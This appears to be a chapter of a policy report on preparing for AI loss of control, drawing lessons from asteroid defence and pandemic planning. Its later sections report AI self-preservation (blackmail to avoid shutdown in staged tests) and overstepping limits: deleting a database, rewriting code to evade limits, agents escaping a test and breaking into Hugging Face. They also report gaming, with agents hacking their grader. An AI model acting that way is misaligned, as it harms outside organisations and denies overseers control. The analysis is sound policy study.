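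The alert was a false alarm, but it did little harm to the astronomers' credibility because they had said from the start that the danger would probably pass. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes the episode as a useful test of the agency's science and notification procedures. No one had to ask which other experts agreed, as Clarke's decision-makers do, because NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the European Space Agency and a third centre, NEODyS, had all calculated the odds.

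No one can calculate the chance that a particular AI system will escape control the way astronomers calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth. Physicists know the laws that govern an asteroid's path, but researchers have no comparable laws for the behaviour of an AI system, so laboratories that tested the same model might reach very different estimates. Waiting also improves the estimate less. Another month of observations made the forecast for the asteroid 2024 YR4 more accurate because the asteroid stayed the same, but a developer may replace an AI system within a month.

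Planetary defence shows that a government can prepare for a hazard without precedent, but it is imperfect evidence about national security institutions because NASA is a civilian agency. The response to nuclear terrorism shows that security institutions can also prepare for such a hazard. In each case officials had something to plan around, which was a calculable frequency for asteroid strikes and an enemy for nuclear terrorism. Climate change had no enemy, but analysts could use the IPCC's projections. Loss of control has no enemy, calculable frequency or comparable projections, so its lack of precedent matters far more. This conclusion rests on only a few cases, and having an enemy does not guarantee action. US agencies neglected the threat from aircraft in 2001 even though al-Qaeda was a known enemy.

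### Planning before a crisis

One common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith and colleagues at RAND think AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to specify, that the US government is unlikely to deal with it mainly by making policy in advance. They think policy is more likely to develop through crises and particular incidents.

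RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents could become a persistent problem as companies build autonomous agents into economic and technical systems. Officials would then have a base rate for small failures, but this would help them with Bounded events only if small and large failures have similar causes, which is uncertain. Officials could learn little about an agent that resists removal from one that deletes a database by mistake. Learning by crisis also can't help with a Strict loss of control, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson afterward.

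Smith and his colleagues still think governments can prepare for a crisis by writing contingency plans. Players in their Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders rarely choose their own agenda. The attacks of 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Chorev and Predd write that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest consequences. They want Washington to plan for an AI crisis whether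 or not its leaders believe the more ambitious forecasts. Predd also co-wrote the exercise report, so the two publications are not independent support for contingency planning.

The main danger of this approach is that officials may substitute a vivid scenario for an estimate. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise policymakers who use war games, worst cases and even science fiction to predict the effects of AI, and who stop thinking in probabilities when they do so. The criticism is fair if officials treat Robot Insurgency as a forecast. It has less force against a modest contingency plan, because officials can calculate how likely the disaster must be for the plan to be worth its cost. Suppose a plan costs $10 million a year to maintain and would reduce the damage from a $30 billion event by a tenth, or $3 billion. It is worth having if the annual chance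 of the event is above one in 300. Nobody can show that the chance is that high, but showing that it is lower would take about 900 years without such an event, during which the technology would have to stay the same. The one-tenth reduction is also a guess, which officials could refine by rehearsing the plan.

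## Pandemic preparedness and its lapses before COVID-19

COVID-19 had many precedents. Influenza pandemics occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and SARS, also a coronavirus disease, reached more than two dozen countries in 2003. Governments had base rates, specialists and written plans. Officials worried about losing control of AI lack most of these. Yet COVID-19 still caught the world off guard "even with knowledge and precedent", as Ikani (2024) observes in *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*. The years before 2020 are therefore a test of how much precedent helps governments prepare for a hazard that can arise without an enemy.

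### How disease entered American security policy

The US intelligence community issued a National Intelligence Estimate on infectious disease in January 2000, 21 years before its first on climate change. The White House began to take the subject seriously in 2005. H5N1 bird flu had killed about half the people known to have caught it, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how poorly the government handled disasters. That November, George W. Bush published a National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, largely for vaccines and antiviral drugs. Congress provided about $6.1 billion within a year. In 2006 the Homeland Security Council, a White House body for domestic threats, gave federal departments more than 300 tasks.

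Intelligence forecasts were fairly specific too. In 2008 the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecast, *Global Trends 2025*, described a new and highly contagious respiratory disease that would probably emerge where people live close to animals, as in parts of China and South-East Asia. The forecast listed a coronavirus like SARS as one possible cause.

In response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress allocated $5.4 billion in emergency funding, according to the Ugandan news site Pulse, and some of it went to a little-known preparedness agency in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A review of the government's response found that officials had struggled even to measure how fast the virus was spreading. The epidemic also led to a new directorate for global health security and biodefence on the National Security Council staff. In 2016 the staff completed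 a 69-page playbook, which set out the questions officials should ask at each stage of an outbreak and the agencies that should answer them. It listed new coronaviruses among the dangers.

### Masks, a directorate and a playbook

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced most of them. By March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while HHS estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, about 290 times as many.

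The failure to refill the stockpile matters less than these figures suggest. Another 85 million masks would have met under three per cent of the estimated need, so the country would have run short anyway without factories that could expand production. The stockpile's other purchases are more revealing, because they show that when money was short, the threat of a deliberate attack took priority over dangers with no attacker. For much of the 2010s, anthrax vaccine took up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget. Officials could reasonably argue that hospitals buy their own masks, whereas no company would make anthrax vaccine without a government customer. But anthrax had also been used as a weapon, in letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

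In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged the National Security Council's health security directorate into a larger one for counterproliferation and biodefence. Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, who had led the health security directorate, left and was not directly replaced. Critics said that no senior White House official now worked only on pandemics. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, replied in March 2020 that Bolton had not dissolved the office. He argued that the council's staff had grown too large, and that combining specialists in arms control, terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction, and global health had made the work stronger because their subjects overlapped.

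Morrison's defence has some merit, because an outbreak can begin with a laboratory accident or an attack, and officials may not know which at first, so health and weapons specialists need to work together. But the merger also placed natural disease in an office whose other subjects all involved adversaries. It is hard to establish how much difference this made in 2020, because countries that had kept their health offices intact also responded late. Trump's officials also called the 2016 playbook dated and said later plans had superseded it.

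### Crimson Contagion

HHS tested some of those later plans in 2019 in a series of events it called Crimson Contagion. City of Chicago (2019) lists four. HHS staff held a tabletop exercise in January, Chicago and Illinois held another in April, and the National Security Council joined a federal seminar in May. The main exercise ran from 13 to 16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), it involved the council, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations.

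The players faced a new strain of H7N9 bird flu that passed easily between people. International tourists spread it from China, according to a HuffPost article that drew on New York Times reporting. By the time the authorities in the exercise declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. A draft report that October gave a toll of 7.7 million people hospitalized and 586,000 dead, or about one death for every 190 cases.

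The worst problem was that HHS could lead the federal response to a pandemic, under a 2016 presidential directive, but could not assign tasks to other departments. HHS also lacked money. It estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous strain appeared, and doubted that it could draw on the main federal disaster fund, because the law did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. American factories could not make enough vaccines, masks or needles, and imports would not fill the gap because other countries would be buying them too.

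The exercise also exposed smaller problems. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used different information systems, and each sent briefings to the National Security Council, so participants were unsure which briefings were official. States did not know how to request supplies, and they closed schools at different times. Some things worked, including virtual meetings and a joint session to plan the main decisions.

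HuffPost reports that the administration did little about many of these lessons. It had little time to act. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed the exercise, signed his covering memorandum on 9 December 2019, and his office issued the report in January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading. Nobody could have built a mask industry between August and January. But HHS had designed the series around problems it noticed during the 2009 pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, so some of the findings confirmed what it already knew.

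In March 2020 Trump used the disaster law that HHS had thought would not apply, and he eventually declared major disasters in all 50 states. The warning about money was more accurate. Congress's first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, became law on 6 March, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case.

HHS was responsible for responding to a pandemic but had no power to command the other departments it would need. CAISI would be in a similar position if its testers found an AI system escaping control. Crimson Contagion is mainly evidence about a health department, though, and a defence ministry could say that disease was never its job.

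### Britain's plan for influenza

Before COVID-19, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic, and it had rehearsed one repeatedly. In October 2016, some 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which lasted three days and was set in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The Independent's *Government's ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* quotes the exercise's conclusion that Britain's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

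Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that governments had failed to learn enough from such exercises and from earlier outbreaks. From 2018, planning for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal also took staff away from work on pandemics, although ministers later argued that it had improved the supply of medicines.

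Hallett's best-known finding is that the United Kingdom "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Its planners treated the illness and deaths as inevitable and thought mainly about how to cope with them, not how to stop the spread. They therefore had little reason to build a system for testing millions of people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected. When a coronavirus arrived instead, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy.

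A later report from the inquiry described the consequences. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but Britain had no widespread testing, tracing or isolation for several months. Officials stopped testing and tracing in the community in March because they lacked tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. The system worked well once ministers had expanded it. Hallett judged Singapore, Australia and Germany better prepared, and all three had markedly lower death rates in the first six months.

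A precedent that resembles the next crisis may help a country prepare, as the deadly SARS outbreak of 2003 may have helped Singapore. But governments can prepare without one, as Australia and Germany did, though SARS had barely touched them. Governments can also ignore a precedent they have studied, as Britain did after rehearsing an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in a small exercise called Alice in 2016.

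A first serious AI incident might therefore not lead officials to prepare adequately for others. If an agent escaped through a cloud provider, officials might prepare thoroughly for escapes through cloud providers and overlook an agent that spread by other means. Hallett also blamed advisers for groupthink and ministers for not challenging the advice they received.

### Why preparations lapse

Money for preparedness tends to follow the last outbreak. Bird flu led to the American influenza strategy of 2005, and Ebola led to the emergency funds of 2014 and the White House directorate. When emergency money runs out, the work has to compete with newer problems for funding unless someone has moved it into an ordinary budget.

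Pandemics are also too infrequent to keep politicians' attention. There were four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2019, which gives an annual chance of about four per cent. The chance of at least one during a four-year presidential term is then

1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 0.15

A president who pays for preparations therefore has about an 85 per cent chance of leaving office before a pandemic tests them. Supplies also expire in the meantime. N95 masks typically have a shelf life of about five years, while the gaps between pandemics since 1918 have been 39, 11, 41 and 11 years. Masks that a government bought after one pandemic and never replaced would have expired before the next.

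When nothing happens, officials can rarely show that their precautions were responsible. The 2009 pandemic similarly left governments open to the charge that they had overreacted, because it was mild. It killed about 12,500 Americans, fewer than many ordinary influenza seasons do.

Voters add to the problem. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. In Malhotra (2012), in *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, the size of the reward is about half a percentage point of the vote for each doubling of relief:

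change in vote share ≈ 0.5 × log₂(new relief / old relief)

If relief spending in a county rose from $1 million to $4 million, the president's party would gain about one percentage point there. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, but this spending gains the president no measurable votes.

The study covered storms, floods and similar disasters, so applying it to pandemics is an inference. Preparedness also made up only about three per cent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, so voters may not have noticed it, and a modest reward would have been hard to detect in the data. Still, the finding offers an explanation for neglect that doesn't depend on what officials believe about the risk. A president could be convinced that a pandemic was coming and still expect relief spending to win his party more votes.

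Living through disasters does not seem to make voters more willing to fund preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in which people who had been through many disasters were no more willing to pay for it than people who had been through few. The researchers blamed a lack of information about what preparedness achieves compared with relief. If they are right, people can learn from a precedent that disasters happen and still not know that prevention is worth the money.

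### Did the warnings fail?

Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence and former naval intelligence officer, has written a book on COVID-19 as an intelligence failure. He thinks there were plenty of general warnings. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) cites commissions, exercises and the testimony of Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, who told Congress in January 2019 that the world remained vulnerable to a large outbreak of contagious disease. In the same testimony, Coats warned of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. In an interview about the book (*Erik Dahl*, Georgetown University Press, 2023), Dahl asks where a decision-maker who wanted to act on all these dangers would start.

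Dahl argues that leaders need specific, credible information and a willingness to listen before they can act effectively. Specific information was poor in early 2020. Chinese officials obstructed reports of the outbreak, and American surveillance missed the virus when it began to spread at low levels in late January and early February. PREDICT, a US programme that searched for animal viruses able to infect people, had lost its funding in September 2019. Trump's intelligence briefer first raised the virus with him on 23 January and said it did not appear very deadly.

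On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe influenza, but he took no decisive action. Dahl thinks unreceptive leadership did more harm in this case than before the attacks of September 2001. But he does not blame Trump alone, because many other governments and several American states were also slow to respond.

Many of Dahl's former colleagues disagree with him, saying that the agencies did warn and that policymakers are responsible for deciding what to do about a warning. Dahl replies that someone has warned of almost every disaster, so by this standard intelligence could never fail. He thinks the agencies' job is to help leaders avoid disaster. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what the job is, and more evidence about 2020 would not settle that question.

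Dahl's demand for specific intelligence suits a terrorist plot better than a pandemic. Police can arrest plotters the day they learn of a plot, but a health department cannot produce a billion masks within a month of learning about a new virus. It has to build factories and settle legal powers years earlier, based on a general warning. Coats's warning was specific enough for those preparations, and officials had learned from Crimson Contagion and Cygnus where to start. Better intelligence would have been most useful for decisions in January and February 2020, such as when to restrict travel or expand testing.

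Containing an escaped AI system would likewise require preparation well in advance. An intelligence chief who waited for a specific warning might get it only after the system had begun to spread.

Dahl wants to strengthen medical intelligence and make the National Center for Medical Intelligence independent. Like Rovner, he thinks spies should concentrate on what public sources cannot provide, such as whether China is understating its infections.

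### Preparedness in late 2026

After COVID-19, American leaders rebuilt much of what had lapsed. Joe Biden restored the National Security Council's health security directorate in January 2021. In December 2022, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House by statute, so a president could not simply abolish it. Malone News' *Dismantling by Attrition (Part 3)*, a critical account in a partisan newsletter, quotes Trump calling the office an "expensive solution to something that won't work" during the 2024 campaign.

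Trump did not abolish the White House's pandemic policy office, but its staff fell from 15 in 2024 to none by the summer of 2025, when Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that the White House had no senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefence. In July 2026 Trump appointed Sara Brenner, a health official who had questioned COVID-19 vaccines, to the office. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* counts her as its only employee, alongside Rachel Idowu, a director for bioresponse on the National Security Council. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) puts the office's staff at two. A former adviser to the office called both women experienced and capable but said they deserved a full staff.

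The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, has also been unsettled. *White House isn’t ready to nominate a new CDC director* (Goodman and Cancryn, 2026) describes thousands of job cuts, some later reversed, and the dismissal of the agency's director after 29 days. The administration says it is returning the agency to its original mission of fighting infectious disease. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* shows that by 18 November 2026 the CDC had a director again, but the posts of influenza division head and US coordinator for global health security were vacant.

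*As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that many world leaders have little interest in preparing for pandemics, barely three years after the end of COVID-19.

Britain, by contrast, has expanded its pandemic preparations. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in its history, with every government department taking part. In March 2026 the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. It covers diseases that spread by several routes, including touch, blood and insects. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the government promises larger stocks of protective equipment and testing supplies, services for mass testing and contact tracing, and a draft bill giving ministers legal options for a range of pathogens.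 It aims to complete the improvements in England by 2030.

Other British bodies are less satisfied. In October the Covid-19 Inquiry found that poor local government planning had contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on adult social care (Ford, 2026, *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*). In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) said that the government "appears complacent" and that most plans address one emergency at a time, although several could happen at once. The committee counted dozens of resilience bodies, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected to the others.

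Infobae's *The Lancet analizó la respuesta al COVID en 20 países* (2026) reports that an international commission judged laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans necessary but insufficient. For example, people in crowded homes cannot isolate, however good the national plan is.

The British strategy's £1 billion covers only the current spending period. *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, a piece in the critical newsletter Trust the Evidence, quotes the condition that later funding is "subject to future spending reviews". Ministers will therefore have to justify the funding to the Treasury again before the work is due to finish, quite possibly without a new pandemic to support their case.

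## Whether misalignment is evidence or speculation

Officials can still doubt that AI systems will escape human control, whereas nobody on a national security council in 2019 doubted that pandemics happen. A sceptical official might argue that forecasts of losing control concern systems nobody has built. Today's systems do misbehave in laboratory tests, the sceptic might add, but researchers stage those tests and experts disagree about what the results mean, so an agency with real enemies should wait for better evidence. Each step of this argument has able defenders, but some steps became harder to defend after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

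### Systems that nobody has built

In May 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed worry about AI systems that had not yet been built. He wrote on social media that someone should have the beginnings of a design for AI smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people. He compared those who worried to people in 1925 demanding safe control of airliners that would cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. The French publication Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun still doubted that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, would lead to human-level intelligence.

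His comparison is a stronger argument against detailed safety rules than against emergency planning. An engineer in 1925 could hardly have written standards for a jet engine, but isolating networks, shutting down data centres and knowing whom to call would help against many kinds of runaway agent. Defence ministries also plan for weapons that rivals have not built yet, because their own ships and aircraft take decades to develop. An AI system might not need human-level intelligence to escape control if it were good enough at hacking and copying itself.

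Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk. By this they mean that its true probability might be zero and that further research could settle whether it is, not that it is unlikely. One of their examples is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was always going to either hit the Earth or miss it, whatever odds astronomers gave before they had measured its path well. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement could rule it out.

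Narayanan and Kapoor also question how a misaligned system would acquire any power. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, where a system that badly misread its instructions would fail. This prediction depends partly on how organisations behave, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which puts speed first, gives some reason to doubt it.

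### Staged tests

Researchers use the word "scheming" for an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, a group linked to UK AISI, compared research on scheming with 1970s experiments in which psychologists tried to teach language to apes. The psychologists were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test. The group saw similar weaknesses in the work on AI. For example, a transcript in which a model appears to lie proves little unless someone has checked what the model does without a prompt that nudges it towards lying. The group wanted stricter experiments but did not conclude that scheming was impossible.

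Their criticism is strong when applied to the best-known demonstration, in which Anthropic let a Claude model discover that it was about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible had a secret. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, the model blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of trials. But Anthropic's researchers had invented the company, planted the secret and left the model few other ways to stay in service, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

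Staged tests can still be useful. Car makers stage crashes, and armed forces stage attacks on their own bases, to learn what can go wrong rather than how often it will. In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If the model had only been playing along with an obvious test, one would expect the reverse. The comparison is only suggestive, because what a model states about its situation may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

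The Center for Humane Technology also cites misbehaviour that nobody had tried to provoke. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database after running commands without authorisation, and a research system from Sakana AI rewrote its own code to get round limits its operators had set. Both incidents were small, but they show that models exceed their limits outside tests designed to provoke it.

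### Expert disagreement and the case for waiting

Estimates of the danger vary widely, and Yann LeCun dismisses the idea altogether. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20 per cent, and that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI until 2026, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 per cent if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

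Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past cases or from a well-tested theory. Nobody has either for extinction by AI, so these estimates are personal judgements expressed as percentages.

Suppose an official gives 80 per cent of the weight to experts who put the risk at zero and 20 per cent to experts who put it at one in ten. Her estimate is then

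0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the 2 per cent estimate is no more reliable than the opinions that went into it, and she should not base a large programme on it. But distrusting the estimate does not justify treating the risk as zero. The widest disagreement is also about extinction, whereas a cheap contingency plan for a smaller disaster can be worth its cost even if that disaster is unlikely. A sceptic who opposes even such a plan needs some reason to think that the chance of the smaller disaster is close to zero.

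Waiting lets a security agency keep its analysts on threats such as Chinese hackers, and next year's evidence about runaway AI should be better than this year's. But waiting is safe only if a convincing warning would come early enough for the agency to finish preparing before the harm occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology's respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come first. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the journalists Sanger and Volz that with exponential progress a government can respond only "too early or too late".

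Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence that would reduce the uncertainty, and to make society more resilient to many kinds of AI failure. They oppose restrictions on who may develop powerful AI, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile. An official can reasonably cite them to oppose a pause in AI development, but not to justify leaving the government without a plan.

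### Official views before the July attack

In 2024 the State Department had a long study that made the case for concern. It had commissioned the study from Gladstone AI, an AI security company, whose researchers interviewed more than 200 people over more than a year, including AI executives, national security officials and specialists in weapons of mass destruction. The Greek newspaper Kathimerini reported that Gladstone named two main dangers: someone could use advanced AI as a weapon, or laboratories could lose control of the systems they were developing. The company thought that, in the worst case, the most advanced AI could threaten humanity with extinction.

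A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the study, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. Governments routinely say this about outside work, so the remark alone is weak evidence of what officials believed. Congress did not enact the legal limits Gladstone had proposed on the computing power developers could use to train models, which is better evidence.

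Gladstone's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, think that officials lose interest in loss of control once China comes up. Jeremie Harris describes people who believe both that AI is uncontrollable and that the United States must build it faster to win. The founders have a commercial interest in official concern, but Donald Trump's conduct in 2026 fits their description. Before the July attack, he postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. An unnamed source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Early in the summer, Trump did sign an order inviting frontier developers to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day safety review, with open-source models exempt.

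### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said an autonomous AI system had carried it out from start to finish. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report. It then moved to contain them.

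METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI, carried out a brief independent investigation. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI initially said that the agents were seeking secret information they could use in their evaluation. METR's investigators thought the main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. "Motive" here means the goal that best explains the agents' behaviour. Given Summerfield's warning about apes, investigators can't safely infer more than that. In both accounts, the agents were not trying to damage Hugging Face or seize power. They still went far beyond their assignment.

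The attack was not a Bounded loss of control, because OpenAI could contain the agents once it knew what they were doing, and nobody has shown damage on the scale of a national emergency. But an operator cannot stop a system it does not know has escaped, and OpenAI did not discover the attack until about a week after it ended.

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their own tests, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and Meta both found breaches they had not known about. Anthropic said its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. In September UK AISI published results from a simulated test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside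 its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Misalignment, bad testing or a cybersecurity problem

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated the July attack as a case of misalignment. In an essay published on 12 September, he wrote that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He has warned that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months if AI keeps accelerating without adequate safeguards. Critics have often dismissed predictions like this as marketing. That explanation fits the break-in poorly, because publicity about it invites investigation as well as showing how capable the models are, and Hugging Face had no such marketing reason to publicise it.

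Christiano reads the attack in the same way and suggests that the behaviour might come from current training, which in his view produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those exceptions are large, but Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has little obvious reason to make OpenAI's failure look worse than it was.

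Another reading is that careless testing was to blame. Engineers had asked the agents to hack and had left a way out, so the agents hacked something real. This fits some of the incidents well, since an agent that believes it is in a simulation may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The remedy would be better test environments. But while a gap in the isolation explains how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, it doesn't explain why hundreds of them pursued a target that nobody had given them.

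The attack can also be seen as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. The agents exploited a flaw in another company's software that a human intruder might also have found, and the owners of vulnerable systems should fix them whoever is attacking. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the cybersecurity industry had stirred up the new fears. This reading will suit security agencies because they already have staff and budgets for hacking. It is correct but incomplete, because a cyber agency usually tries to find the person behind an intrusion, and in July there was no such person to arrest or deter.

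These readings are compatible, since a misaligned agent can escape through a badly configured test and then exploit weak software. They differ over what would have happened if the agents had not been misaligned, and Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Let H be the claim that capable agents tend to pursue goals outside their instructions, and let E be the attack. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

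An official might give H a 5 per cent chance before an attack like July's. If she thinks such an attack had a 60 per cent chance of happening if H is true and a 15 per cent chance if H is false, her estimate should rise to about 17 per cent. If she blames bad testing, and puts the chance of such an attack if H is false at 50 per cent instead, her estimate should rise only to about 6 per cent. Staged demonstrations do little to persuade sceptics for the same reason. Sceptics think researchers could have produced them whether or not H is true.

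UK AISI's tests help narrow this disagreement. In the Astra simulation, it put two models through similar trials and counted attacks that nobody had requested, which is closer to the controlled comparison that Summerfield and his colleagues wanted. A rate of 29.2 per cent is hard to attribute to a one-off accident. The increase from 6.3 per cent is harder to interpret, because UK AISI counted completed attacks, and a less skilled model may attempt them just as often but fail.

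### Washington's first response

On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States did not win in AI. Four days later, in a social media post, he rejected new guardrails and wrote that only China was happy about the alarm. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told Fox News that the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, were part of a coordinated media operation to scare the public.

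Security officials mostly talked about rivals. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called AI a race the United States could not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which cited Politico. At a cybersecurity conference, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, described responsible handling of AI as keeping it from adversaries, and did not directly address the agents that had broken loose. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, objected that a runaway AI system could harm the Pentagon as easily as any other organisation. He said the Pentagon was well able to assess such risks but had so far avoided the responsibility.

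These officials' public silence does not reliably show what they believed. Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy post at the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". Other former officials said that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but were unwilling to defy Trump.

Members of Congress reacted more strongly. The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, as Axios reported in September, and House Democrats proposed a select committee on AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to switch off advanced models and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. This comes much closer to a power to contain AI than the rules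 on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons that other legislators had proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause the development of advanced AI until a regulator had set safety limits. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new majorities would investigate the AI companies.

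### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created a task force on 4 October, five days after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with him. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI, and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, its chair. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of technology, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority.

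At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a 120-day charter. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It also assigned Michael to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules.

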